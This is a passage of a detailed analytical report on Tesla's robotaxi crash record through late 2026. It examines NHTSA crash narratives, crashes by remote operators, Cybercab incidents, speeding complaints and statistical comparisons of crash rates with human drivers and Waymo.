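A safety monitor was aboard in all 18 crashes. Some Austin cars had carried passengers without a monitor since January 22, and in February it was unclear whether any of that month's crashes involved such a car. Tesla's later disclosures showed that none did. This is slightly favorable to Tesla, but there were few such cars and they had not driven far. In April, the crash record offered almost no basis for judging the Dallas and Houston launch, because it covered cars with an employee ready to step in, and nobody knows how many other crashes those employees prevented.

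### The July 2025 crash that became an injury

In one of the first crashes, in July 2025, an SUV rear-ended a Model Y that was yielding to cross traffic in a right-turn lane in Austin. The Model Y had stopped and then crept forward at up to 2 miles an hour. Tesla first reported only property damage. In December, it changed the entry to a minor injury with hospitalization, according to EVXL's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles*.

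The injured person was Tesla's safety monitor, who later reported pain and sought a medical evaluation. In these reports, "hospitalization" can mean only that someone sought such an evaluation.

Tesla may have changed the report simply because the order requires companies to correct reports when they learn something new, and injuries of this kind often become apparent late. It may also have hidden something, as EVXL suggested by calling the change a quiet revision. The date the monitor told Tesla about the injury isn't public. If the monitor did so in July, Tesla broke the rules by waiting until December to correct the report.

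### The withheld narratives

Each report has standard entries, such as the car's speed, what it hit and whether anyone was hurt. It also has a narrative, a paragraph in which the company explains what happened. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was operating within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA asks them to mark only the words that need protecting.

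For almost a year, Tesla withheld every crash narrative, replacing each with a single line saying that it might contain confidential business information. Waymo, Zoox, Aurora, Nuro, Avride and May Mobility published detailed accounts. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, Tesla argued that it would "suffer financial harm" if the information came out, because competitors could use it to assess its progress.

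This argument is weak. Tesla's competitors had the same concern and published anyway, and Waymo would probably have learned little from reading that a pedicab had clipped a parked car's mirror. The secrecy also hurt Tesla. "SUV, 2 miles an hour, minor injury" doesn't show who hit whom, and in that crash it turned out that someone had run into the Tesla. Without such details, several critics assumed the worst. Gioino treated all 14 crashes as evidence that the cars drove badly, although some were plainly other people's fault.

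In May 2026 Tesla refiled its old reports without the confidentiality claim. All 17 narratives through March became public within days of Reuters' article, in which Reuters had reported that only Tesla was withholding them. Tesla does not appear to have explained the change. It has continued to publish narratives for later crashes but kept its response to NHTSA's Cybercab audit confidential.

### What the narratives showed

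The 17 crashes in Austin from July 2025 through March 2026 break down as follows:

| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stationary Tesla | 6 | 0 |
| Another driver hit a moving Tesla | 2 | 2 and 6 |
| The software drove into a fixed or parked object | 5 | 1 to 18 |
| A remote operator drove into an object | 2 | 8 and 9 |
| A tire burst on uneven pavement and then hit a curb | 1 | 17 |
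| A dog ran into the road | 1 | 27 |

The average speed was just under 6 miles an hour. Thirteen of the 17 reports recorded property damage only, two recorded no injuries and two recorded minor injuries.

Other people caused eight of the crashes. Four were ordinary rear-end collisions. In the others, a bus turned too tightly and scraped a waiting Tesla with its bicycle rack, a pedicab clipped a mirror, someone on a motor scooter hit the back of a Tesla and rode off along the sidewalk, and a car reversed the wrong way out of a parking aisle. Alvarez and Electrek seldom agree about Tesla, but both read the crash narratives as largely favorable to the company.

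Electrek reasonably asks whether the software's caution contributes to some rear-end crashes. A driver behind the Tesla may see it start to move, look left for traffic and follow, then hit it when it hesitates. The July crash in the turn lane could have happened that way. Hesitation can't explain most of the other crashes, in which the Tesla was waiting at a red light or a stop sign, as any driver would have.

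The five collisions with objects are the clearest evidence against the software. A Model Y backed into a wooden utility pole after encountering a blocked alley, and another backed into a curb while parking. A third turned into a parking lot and hit a chain across the entrance. The other two each caught a side mirror, one on a trailer hitch sticking into a street and the other on the bed of a parked tow truck. An attentive driver would normally avoid all five collisions. None hurt anyone, but they show that the cars sometimes misjudged small objects and tight spaces.

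Electrek suspects radar or ultrasonic sensors, the short-range detectors many cars use for parking, would have helped. That is plausible for the pole, which was directly behind a slowly reversing car, but less clear for a thin chain or a hitch at mirror height.

The incidents involving the burst tire and the dog are harder to classify. Alvarez counts both as contacts by Tesla's system, which is accurate but a little harsh, because the car with the burst tire was pulling over as it should, and the other car had slowed and steered away from the dog, which ran off afterward.

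Tesla wrote all these accounts, and they are not always consistent. In a June 2026 case, Tesla wrote that a Model Y had stopped behind an SUV in an Austin parking lot before the SUV reversed into it. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) pointed out that a standard entry in the same report gave the Tesla's movement as "Backing". This may be a clerical error, but whether the Tesla was reversing bears on who was at fault.

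### Collisions under remote control

The most important new information in May was that Tesla's remote operators had crashed two cars. Both times the software had needed help and a safety monitor had called for support:

- In July 2025 a Model Y had stopped at the side of a street and would not continue. The operator took control, accelerated, turned left across the street, went over a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. The report lists a minor injury, presumably to the monitor, since there were no passengers.
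- In January 2026 an operator took over a stopped car and drove it straight into a temporary construction barricade at 9 miles an hour.

Both cars were within the 10-mile-an-hour limit that Tesla later gave Senator Markey, and an employee aboard each could see the obstacle directly, yet the operator hit it. This makes the crashes more worrying than their speeds alone would. In Dallas and Houston, nobody would be in the car to shout a warning or brake.

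A third case involving a remote operator followed in Houston in May, within about six weeks of the launch. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), published in a newsletter by a critic of Tesla, had identified five such cases in NHTSA's data by late November. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not proceed by itself before the operator took over. In two of the reports, Tesla's entries did not identify a remote operator, and only the narratives showed that one was involved. Those must be the two early Austin cases, because Electrek found that the Houston report was the first in which Tesla filled in that entry correctly.

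Motorhead also objects that Tesla reported its driving system as "verified engaged" in all five crashes even though a person was driving. This is at least partly because the order counts a system as engaged if it was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

Five crashes cannot show how risky remote driving is, because Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators take over. Electrek wrote, and BGR later repeated, that every remote intervention in a crash report "ended in a collision", but crash reports leave out interventions that ended safely. Five crashes would be an alarming record if operators had driven the cars 200 times, but a good one if they had driven them 50,000 times.

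Tesla has accepted the risk of remote driving, which its main competitor, Waymo, has avoided almost entirely. Motorhead found no case of remote driving in more than 2,700 reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021. Waymo told Senator Markey that its emergency staff can prompt a stuck car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the wheels at a fixed angle, and that they had never done so outside training.

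### The crashes in Dallas and Houston

Published accounts identify three crashes in the two cities since April 18:

| Month (2026) | City | What the car hit | Speed (mph) | Who was driving | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Houston | Tree stump | 2 | Remote operator | Property damage |
| May | Dallas | Metal chain | 5 | Software | No passenger aboard |
| September | Dallas | Pothole | about 29 | Software | A rider said they sought medical care |

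In the Houston case, a Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road and needed help to get out. While an operator was guiding it back, it went onto a grassy slope and hit what Tesla called a "hidden tree stump". No one was hurt and the car didn't need a tow. Electrek reported that Tesla had only about three active cars in Houston at the time, and took a rescue in such a small fleet as a sign that the cars often need rescuing. One rescue is not enough to support that, although it fits Musk's account of cars that get stuck.

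The Dallas chain crash is more revealing because it repeated an earlier mistake. The car turned right into a parking lot and drove into a thin chain across the entrance. Another Model Y had done almost exactly the same thing in Austin eight months earlier, at 6 miles an hour. Tesla had time between the two crashes to add that case to its training. Either the software still could not detect thin chains reliably, or any fix did not carry over to a different chain and entrance.

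The pothole crash is the only one of the three with a reported injury. According to Tesla's summary, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, the car was going straight near a work zone with two riders aboard when it drove over the pothole. One rider "alleged they sought medical care", and the report lists a minor injury with hospitalization.

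The evidence doesn't show that the incident was as serious as it sounds. The order required Tesla to report the allegation whether or not it was true, and nothing published shows what the injury was or whether a doctor confirmed it. Human drivers often hit potholes at 29 miles an hour. But a jolt strong enough to send a passenger to a doctor is a failure of the ride, and the work zone was a reason to slow down.

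Three is a minimum, because Motorhead's total includes 24 crashes of cars without a monitor but does not give the city for each one. Dallas and Houston accounted for very roughly a quarter of Tesla's driverless miles by mid-October, so if crashes followed mileage, about six of the 24 would have happened there. The actual number could easily be three, but the press could plausibly have missed a few more.

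### Totals through September 2026

Tesla's 43 reported crashes consist of 19 with a safety monitor aboard and 24 without, by Motorhead's count. The 24 began in May:

| Month (2026) | Crashes without a monitor |
|---|---|
| May | 3 |
| June | 3 |
| July | 3 |
| August | 9 |
| September | 6 |

Reported crashes jumped in August, during a summer when Tesla was adding cars quickly. A larger fleet will have more crashes even if each car drives as well as before, so the counts alone don't show whether crashes rose faster than mileage. The September figure may also rise, since Tesla has reported at least one earlier crash late.

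Causes are known for the first 22 crashes, the last of which happened in June. Other people caused 11 of them, if Tesla's account of the Austin parking lot crash is right. Of the other 11, the software was driving in eight and a remote operator in three. The two other cases from that spring were much like the earlier ones. In one, the SUV reversed into a Model Y, and in the other, a construction truck stopped abruptly on a narrowed Austin street and then backed into the Tesla behind it. Removing the monitors had not yet changed the kinds of crashes, although four driverless cases are too few to be sure.

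Some collisions may be missing from the data. In August a rider in Austin filmed a driverless Model Y approaching a row of plastic posts that marked a curb extension, backing away, then approaching again and driving through them, according to TechRadar's *Tesla’s Robotaxi gets caught crashing through bollards*. The order counts an impact as a crash only if it causes, or allegedly causes, damage or injury, so Tesla may not have had to report this one if the posts sprang back undamaged. Shortly before the incident, Tesla's head of AI had told investors that the program had an "impeccable safety record" and "zero notable incidents". Since 22 crashes had been reported by July, "impeccable" was an exaggeration, and whether there were "zero notable incidents" depends on what counts as notable.

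### The Cybercab's first eight crashes

NHTSA's data included eight Cybercab crashes by mid-November. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reports that four involved driverless cars in Austin and four involved cars with a human supervisor, a steering wheel and pedals.

The four driverless crashes all happened at about 5 miles an hour or less, according to the Turkish technology site Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. They are probably four minor cases that Loynds describes. One Cybercab hit a pothole at 5 miles an hour, another crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the curb at 3, and other drivers hit two more, one in a parking lot and one in traffic. The sidewalk crash is the most troubling despite its low speed, because people walk there.

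The more serious crashes happened during test drives in Austin, Tampa, Philadelphia and Lehi, Utah. The Lehi car hit an SUV at 11 miles an hour, and nobody went to a hospital. Another test car, apparently the one in Philadelphia, crashed with a passenger car at 53 miles an hour, by far the highest speed in any of the published accounts. The entry for injuries in that crash is "unknown". Test drivers take the cars onto faster roads than the public service uses, so the harder crashes don't show that the software drives worse when someone is watching.

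The sources disagree about one injury. Loynds reports a minor injury with a hospital visit after an Austin crash at 5 miles an hour, but doesn't make clear whether anyone was supervising the car. Webtekno writes that both crashes with injuries happened on faster test drives. Motorhead's figures for August and September include only one driverless crash with a hospital visit, the one at the Dallas pothole, which suggests Webtekno is right that a test driver was present in Austin. But 5 miles an hour is not fast, so at least one of the Loynds and Webtekno articles has a detail wrong.

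Adding the eight crashes to Tesla's 43 would probably count the driverless ones twice. Most of the test-drive crashes seem to be missing from Tesla's total, since the 18 Model Y crashes before the launch account for all but one of Motorhead's 19 crashes with an employee aboard.

Dallas has had public Cybercab rides only since November 19. Tesla has until December 15 to report any minor crash there in November, so the lack of reported Cybercab crashes in the city means very little so far.

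### Errors without a crash

NHTSA's crash data doesn't include driving errors that don't cause a crash, such as running a red light. When the agency reviewed its crash-reporting order in May 2026, it declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. Evidence about such errors comes from riders' videos, the police and complaints to NHTSA, none of which reliably shows how common the errors are.

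Riders' videos of cars driving erratically and possibly breaking traffic laws led NHTSA to contact Tesla one day after its Austin launch in June 2025, according to Fortune (2025). EVXL documented cars entering the wrong lane, braking for no visible reason and letting passengers out in the middle of an intersection.

Lieutenant William White, who oversees self-driving car safety for the Austin police, told Reuters that Tesla's cars tended to ignore posted speed limits. On test rides in 2025, he consistently found them driving 5 miles an hour over the limit. Tesla answered that it was safer to keep up with the flow of traffic. White replied that the police would never advocate programming a car to speed.

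Tesla's answer has some merit. A car that is much slower than surrounding traffic invites risky overtaking, and most human drivers exceed the limit by about that much. But Tesla also certifies to the state that its cars can obey traffic law, and its answer suggests that the speeding was deliberate. The answer is also hard to reconcile with keeping the cars off freeways, if Tesla does that for safety.

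White's overall assessment was favorable. As of May, Tesla had no major crashes or traffic citations in Austin and had generally responded to the city's questions. The lack of citations is weak evidence of good driving, since few drivers get a ticket for going 5 miles an hour over the limit.

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The petitioner's evidence is three videos. The agency opened a review on October 9. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles, both Model Ys and Cybercabs, and lists no crashes or injuries.

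Anyone can file such a petition, and NHTSA opens a review to decide whether to grant it, so the review is not a finding against Tesla. Three videos can show that the cars sped on those occasions, but not how often they speed. The allegation is plausible, though, given what White observed on ordinary streets. School zones are also difficult for the software, because the lower limit usually applies only at certain hours or while a light is flashing, and the car has to recognize when. NHTSA's summary includes no response from Tesla. If the agency grants the petition, it will open a formal defect investigation, which can lead to a recall.

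## Are the cars safer or more dangerous than human drivers?

The evidence does not settle the question. When Tesla opened in Dallas and Houston, critics had calculated that its Austin cars crashed four to nine times as often as human drivers. But they had counted every Tesla crash, however minor, and compared that with a much less complete count of human crashes. By mid-October 2026, Tesla's cars had driven more than 3 million miles without a monitor, and the company reported no injuries or airbag deployments. If that account is complete, average drivers would probably have done worse over the same distance. The cars have driven too few miles in Dallas and Houston to judge their safety in either city.

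### The estimate at the time of the launch

EVXL and Gioino both published the critics' figure of one crash per 57,000 miles in February. The figure comes from dividing the estimated 800,000 miles Tesla's cars had driven by mid-January by the 14 crashes Tesla had reported in Austin.

Both numbers are uncertain. Tesla later reported another January crash, which would make the rate one crash per 53,000 miles. The mileage came from a chart in Tesla's earnings report, which journalists read differently. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* put the total at 500,000 miles through November, while Gioino put it at 700,000 "paid miles". With the nine crashes reported for that period, the rate is one crash per 56,000 miles using Electrek's total, or one per 78,000 using Gioino's. If "paid" miles leave out driving between rides, the cars drove farther than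 either total, and their true crash rate was lower.

The crash count also depends on luck, and a fleet with the same underlying risk could easily have had 10 or 20 crashes over that distance. For an observed count of 14, the usual statistical method for rare events (the Poisson distribution) gives a 95 percent range of about 7.7 to 23.5 crashes. Over 800,000 miles, that range runs from one crash per 34,000 miles to one per 105,000.

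### Which human benchmark?

How bad this looks depends on the human figure beside it:

| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Tesla's crash rate relative to it | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes reported to police | 500,000 | 9 times | 5 to 15 times |
| Including unreported crashes | 200,000 | 3.5 times | 2 to 6 times |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 times | 2 to 7 times |
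| Tesla's figure for major collisions | 699,000 | 12 times | 7 to 21 times |

The last row is included only as a warning. Tesla defines a major collision as one in which an airbag or similar restraint deploys, and published accounts of the 14 crashes don't mention any deployments. Average drivers would have had about one major collision over 800,000 miles.

The figure of 200,000 miles is an estimate, but a reasonable one. Tesla cites NHTSA's estimates that police never hear about 60 percent of crashes that only damage property and 32 percent of those that injure someone. About 72 percent of the crashes that police record only damage property. Together these figures imply 2.2 crashes for every one that police record, or one per 226,000 miles.

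Tesla's own benchmark for minor collisions is less reliable than it looks. For major collisions, the company divides the country's total mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. It has no such national count for minor collisions, so it assumes that all drivers have the same ratio of minor to major collisions as people who drive Teslas themselves, about three to one. The resulting benchmark mixes national data with Tesla data, though Gioino described it as the rate for Tesla drivers and others have called it the rate for all Americans.

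Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* gives shorter distances for the same two benchmarks, 505,000 and 178,000 miles, perhaps for a different mix of roads. Tesla's rate was about three times the human rate under the 178,000-mile benchmark.

All these averages include teenagers and drunk drivers. Someone choosing between a Robotaxi and an Uber would want to know how the car compares with a sober adult who drives for a living, and none of the benchmarks measures that.

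### Every bump against police reports only

A much bigger problem is that the crash counts for Tesla and for human drivers include different things. Tesla has to report it when one of its cars scrapes a pole at walking pace, but a person who does the same in a parking garage usually tells nobody. Even the estimates of unreported crashes probably miss many such scrapes.

Tesla's definitions also require a more severe crash than the federal crash reports do. The federal rule Tesla cites for its definitions sets a threshold of a 5-mile-an-hour change in speed within 0.15 seconds. If Tesla applies that threshold to minor collisions, it does not count a car backing into a pole at 1 mile an hour. The average speed in the 17 Austin crashes through March was under 6 miles an hour, so many of them would probably not count either.

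The February method can be badly misleading when applied to Waymo. In June, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) matched 648 Waymo crashes from the same federal reports with 116 million miles of driving in four metropolitan areas, or one crash per 179,000 miles. Human drivers have one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, so Waymo's cars would seem nearly three times as dangerous. Yet every careful study that uses the same definition of a crash for Waymo and human drivers has found Waymo's cars much safer.

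*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) allows a rough correction. It used a language model to judge, from 2,450 crash reports across all the companies, whether a reasonable person would have told the police. The result was yes for 19 percent, and yes or maybe for 26 percent. If Tesla's crashes were typical, three or four of its 14 were serious enough to report to the police, or one per 220,000 to 300,000 miles. The comparable human rate must be somewhere between one per 200,000 and one per 500,000 miles, because people don't report every crash they should.

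On that basis, Tesla's cars in Austin crashed at roughly one to two times the rate of average drivers. Even if average drivers have one such crash every 500,000 miles, they would have had four or more over the same distance about 8 percent of the time by chance. The claim that the cars crashed at nine times the human rate was wrong, but in April there was no good evidence that they were as safe as human drivers.

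Tesla's supporters often make the mistake of leaving out crashes that other people caused. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi caused no crashes or accidents in a month*, reported that from mid-June to mid-July the only two incidents involved human drivers hitting stationary Teslas. But the human benchmarks include drivers who were hit while waiting at a red light, so if Tesla's count excludes such crashes, the human count must too. A month was also too short to tell much. Judging from its total mileage and growth, the fleet probably drove around 100,000 miles in that time, and a person who crashes once per 200,000 miles on average has about a 60 percent chance of driving that far without a crash.

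### The effect of the monitors

The monitors biased the February comparison in Tesla's favor. Electrek's main objection was that every car in the data had an employee aboard whose job was to prevent crashes. An ordinary driver has no such help, so the 14 crashes reflect the combined performance of the software and the employee.

This bias and the unequal counting skew the comparison in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. The only way to remove the problem is to look at cars without monitors, which had driven very little by April.

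### "Zero notable incidents" in 380,000 miles

Elluswamy answered Tesla's critics on its July earnings call, telling investors that there had been "zero notable incidents" in the 380,000 miles its cars had driven without monitors. He said that any reported incidents involved "other actors impacting us when we were stationary", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*.

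That was not true. In May, a car without a safety monitor had driven into a chain in Dallas, and a remote operator had backed another into a tree stump in Houston. Tesla had reported both crashes to NHTSA.

Tesla has not defined "notable". Suppose it means a major collision, which is a generous but natural reading. At one per 699,000 miles, average human drivers would have about 0.54 major collisions in 380,000 miles, and a 58 percent chance of having none. With Villpress's benchmark, that chance is 47 percent. An average group of human drivers could therefore have made the same claim about half the time.

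This record can't support Elluswamy's claim that it proved the experts wrong about needing lidar, radar and detailed maps. Cars that were only as safe as average would have had about a 50 percent chance of achieving the same result. Tesla would have needed about 2.1 million miles without a major collision to say with 95 percent confidence that its cars were safer than average.

### From July to the end of September

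The fleet came close to that distance within ten weeks. On September 3, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (Dow, 2026) reported that the fleet had reached 1 million miles. By the end of the month, the total was nearly 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometers), according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026).

Motorhead's count of 24 crashes without a monitor covers the same period:

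| Cars without a monitor, 2026 | Miles | Reported crashes | Miles per crash | Range from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 22 to about the end of August | 1.0 million | 18 | 56,000 | 35,000 to 94,000 |
| September | 1.0 million | 6 | 165,000 | 76,000 to 450,000 |
| Total | 2.0 million | 24 | 83,000 | 56,000 to 130,000 |

The total had passed 3.3 million miles by October 21, but the count of 24 crashes stops at the end of September. Dividing the miles by the crashes would give one crash per 138,000 miles, which would greatly understate the crash rate.

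Removing the monitors did not noticeably raise the crash rate. The total rate without them was one crash per 83,000 miles, somewhat lower than the estimate with them, though the ranges overlap. Either the monitors had not been preventing many minor crashes, or the software had improved enough to compensate.

Robotaxi crashes surged in August and September, but mileage grew much faster. Motorhead instead describes a deterioration in miles per collision. The second million miles had a third as many crashes as the first, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 1 percent of the time. This result is provisional, because Tesla has filed at least one report late before, and three or four more reports for September would make chance a reasonable explanation.

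The same federal reports allow a rough comparison with Waymo, which had one crash per 179,000 miles. Tesla's crash rate was about twice that over the whole period, and close to it in September. NHTSA advises against comparing companies this way, and the comparison probably makes Tesla look better than it should, because many of Waymo's reports date from before June 2025, and until then companies had to report more minor collisions.

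By Jang's proportions, about five or six of Tesla's 24 crashes were serious enough to report to the police, or one per 320,000 to 430,000 miles. That is within the plausible range for human drivers, so the best guess is that Tesla's driverless cars did about as well as the average driver on minor and moderate crashes. They avoid freeways, where there are fewer crashes per mile, so a comparison restricted to city streets would probably make them look better. On the other hand, for much of the year they did not drive in the early hours of the morning, when more people drive drunk or tired.

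### Tesla's October safety report

Tesla published its first Robotaxi safety report on October 22. A machine-written brief on the Chinese news site DoNews gives the report's main figures. In 4.99 million kilometers (3.1 million miles) through October 18, the fleet had no injuries, airbag deployments, or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had nine crashes with injuries and four with airbag deployments.

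The brief has at least one error, since it lists California among the states covered and Tesla has no driverless cars there. Its mileage figure is consistent with the other published totals.

These figures are far stronger evidence than the July claim because the cars had driven eight times as far. If four airbag deployments were expected, average drivers would have none only 2 percent of the time. The chance that average drivers would have as few injuries as the cars did is about 1 in 8,000.

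There are three reasons to discount this result, though not to dismiss it.

Tesla had told NHTSA about an alleged injury in September, from the pothole crash in Dallas. The safety report may leave out unconfirmed injuries or pothole crashes. Counting this one hardly changes the comparison, because average drivers would be expected to have nine and would have one or none only about 0.1 percent of the time. But outsiders can't check what else Tesla's definition excludes.

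Second, driverless cars are often empty. In Jang's sample, 52 percent of crashed driverless cars had nobody inside, compared with 3 percent of those with someone supervising. Crashes of empty cars can't injure occupants, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one. If this halved the expected number of injuries to between four and five, average drivers would have one or none about 6 percent of the time. The evidence would still favor Tesla, but no longer overwhelmingly.

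Third, the airbag benchmark may be too high. The benchmark of four deployments in 3.1 million miles is close to Tesla's rate of one major collision per 699,000 miles, which Tesla derives from crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Many cars need a tow after a crash that set off no airbag. If half of the crashes in Tesla's rate set off no airbag, the expected number of deployments would fall to about two, and average drivers would have about a one-in-seven chance of having none over the same distance.

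Even with these discounts, the October figures make it more likely than not that the cars hurt fewer people per mile than average drivers do. Nobody could have concluded that in April. The figures don't show how much safer the cars are, and they provide almost no evidence about deaths. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so Tesla's cars would need to drive around 250 million miles without a death to show that their rate was lower.

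On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether that total included supervised driving. For all of it to be unsupervised, weekly mileage would have had to grow by about 18 percent every week after mid-October. The fleet was growing fast enough to make that possible, but any crash rate based on the total would be unreliable until Tesla says which miles it includes.

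### Tesla's claims for customers' cars

Tesla's best-known safety figures are for FSD (Supervised), the system owners use, rather than for its robotaxis. *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data* (O'Kane, 2025) reports the company's November 2025 claim that owners using the system in North America drove around 5 million miles before a major collision. That is about seven times Tesla's figure for the average American. More recently, the company has claimed nine times fewer major collisions.

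Because an owner supervises each of these cars, the figures can't show how often a Model Y with an empty front seat would crash in Dallas.

The trend in these figures is somewhat concerning, though, because Robotaxi runs on related software. Motorhead counted about 350 crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance in the first nine months of 2025, and 950 in the same months of 2026. Active FSD subscriptions grew by only 67 percent over the year. Subscribers may be using the software for more of their driving. The share of miles driven on city streets, where driving is harder, also rose from 36 to 42 percent. Either change could explain part of the increase in crashes, even if the software hasn't gotten worse.

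### Dallas and Houston separately

The data for the two cities are enough to calculate a crash rate, but not to conclude whether the cars are safer or more dangerous than human drivers. The table uses Tesla's mileage through October 18 and the three crashes through September that published accounts identify.

| | Dallas | Houston |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a monitor | 608,130 | 226,000 |
| Identified crashes | 2 | 1 |
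| Miles per crash | 304,000 | 226,000 |
| Range from chance alone | 84,000 to 2.5 million | 41,000 to 8.9 million |
| Major collisions expected of average drivers | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that average drivers would have none | 42 percent | 72 percent |

The ranges are so wide that they are consistent with almost any view of the cars' safety. The rates probably make the cars look safer than they are, because the press may have missed some crashes and the mileage covers two and a half more weeks than the crash count. No published account describes a major collision in either city, but average human drivers could well have avoided one too.

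Results from Austin are somewhat useful because the software is much the same, but cities differ. *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (Archer, 2026) describes a study that found robotaxis safer than human drivers, with the widest gap in Phoenix. A company that does well on wide, dry, regular streets may not do as well in Houston's rain.

Waymo's experience in Atlanta gives an idea of how many miles cars must drive in a city before their safety can be compared with that of human drivers. An older version of Waymo's safety page left Atlanta out of its comparisons because the cars had driven too few miles there. In June 2026, after 5.4 million miles in the city, Waymo reported that its cars had 94 percent fewer crashes with airbag deployments than human drivers and 86 percent fewer with injuries, both statistically significant. By mid-October, Tesla had driven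 about a ninth as far in Dallas and a twenty-fourth as far in Houston.

### What a stronger study looks like

Several groups have compared Waymo with human drivers much more carefully than anyone has yet compared Tesla. Jang summarizes the main studies.

Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published two studies comparing its driverless cars with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. The first covered 7.1 million miles without anyone at the wheel and found 55 percent fewer police-recorded crashes and 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. The researchers adjusted the human figures for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The February estimates for Tesla did not include these adjustments. The second study extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. The biggest improvement was in collisions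 between vehicles at intersections.

A team led by Luigi Di Lillo of the reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. This avoids disputes over what counts as a crash, because an incident is counted only if someone seeks payment for it. Jang reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Those totals are 88 and 92 percent lower than expected for human drivers in the same areas, who would have had about 75 and 25. The reductions were nearly as large when Waymo was compared only with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features. The method mostly measures crashes for which Waymo might be to blame, and it provides little evidence about those that other people caused.

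The most independent of these studies comes from Eric Teoh and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund. Its independence matters because Waymo's own researchers did much of the earlier work. Teoh and colleagues found in 2026 that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's latest claim is 95 percent fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). The two figures don't conflict, because Waymo's covers rarer, more severe crashes.

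Some experts remained unconvinced in early 2026. David Zipper, a senior fellow at MIT's Mobility Initiative, wrote that nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human", as Fortune (2026) reported. His objection is that the trips may not be comparable, because a robotaxi company chooses its streets, hours and weather. Teoh's result makes this hard to maintain about Waymo unless the remaining differences between the trips are very large, but Zipper's statement still fairly describes what is known about Tesla.

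Much of the data for a similar study of Tesla now exists. The company publishes its driverless mileage by city, and its crash reports have included narratives since May. A researcher would still need the mileage by type of road and time of day, a benchmark for human drivers on the same streets in Dallas and Houston, and a rule, set in advance, for which crashes count. Tesla's cars would also need to drive more miles. Lambert puts Waymo's total at 271.3 million miles through June, including 50.7 million in the second quarter. At that quarter's pace, Waymo's cars drive as many miles in about six days as Tesla's driverless cars had driven in total through mid-October.

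### Comparing crashes without mileage

Jang's crash-type paper, dated November 2026, compares the kinds of crashes that self-driving cars and human drivers have, regardless of the total number, so it needs no mileage data. A language model sorted the companies' crash narratives into the categories used in a national sample of police reports. The comparison covers 828 crashes from 2021 to 2024.

Two differences appeared under every definition Jang tried. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. The share involving only one vehicle was also smaller for driverless cars, at 19 to 56 percent of the human share. In the more serious rear-end collisions, the driverless car was far more likely to be the one in front.

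None of this shows whether driverless cars crash less often than human drivers. It also doesn't directly cover Tesla's robotaxis, which started in 2025. Under the stricter of Jang's two definitions of "driverless", all but one of the 456 crashes involved Waymo cars.

The paper is still useful as a warning about Tesla's narratives. In 26 crashes, the standard entries showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle. The language model, using only the companies' descriptions, identified seven of them. Companies evidently tend to describe collisions in a way that makes their own car seem passive, so anyone who assigns blame from Tesla's narratives should check them against the other entries in each report.

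Jang's data can also help identify weaknesses in a small fleet. Fewer than 4 percent of the crashes that could be classified in that data were collisions with a fixed object, such as a pole or a tree. Of Tesla's first 22 crashes, seven were collisions with a pole, a curb, a fence, a barricade, a tree stump or a chain. Jang excludes parking lots, which might remove three of the seven, but four would still be an unusually large share. Remote operators were driving in three of those four. Compared with the rest of the industry, Tesla's most distinctive problem in its first year was therefore hitting stationary objects, often with a remote operator driving.

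## How did the launch measure up to Tesla's promises and investors' hopes?

The launch fell far short of Musk's forecast. He had said Tesla would reach half the US population by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 it added two cities with about one car in each. By December 2026, Tesla had missed every major target for the service's size that had come due. Several Wall Street analysts called the rollout slow, though some approved of the caution. But driverless mileage grew quickly in the second half of 2026, at least as fast as Tesla had predicted in July.

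### Why investors cared about a handful of cars

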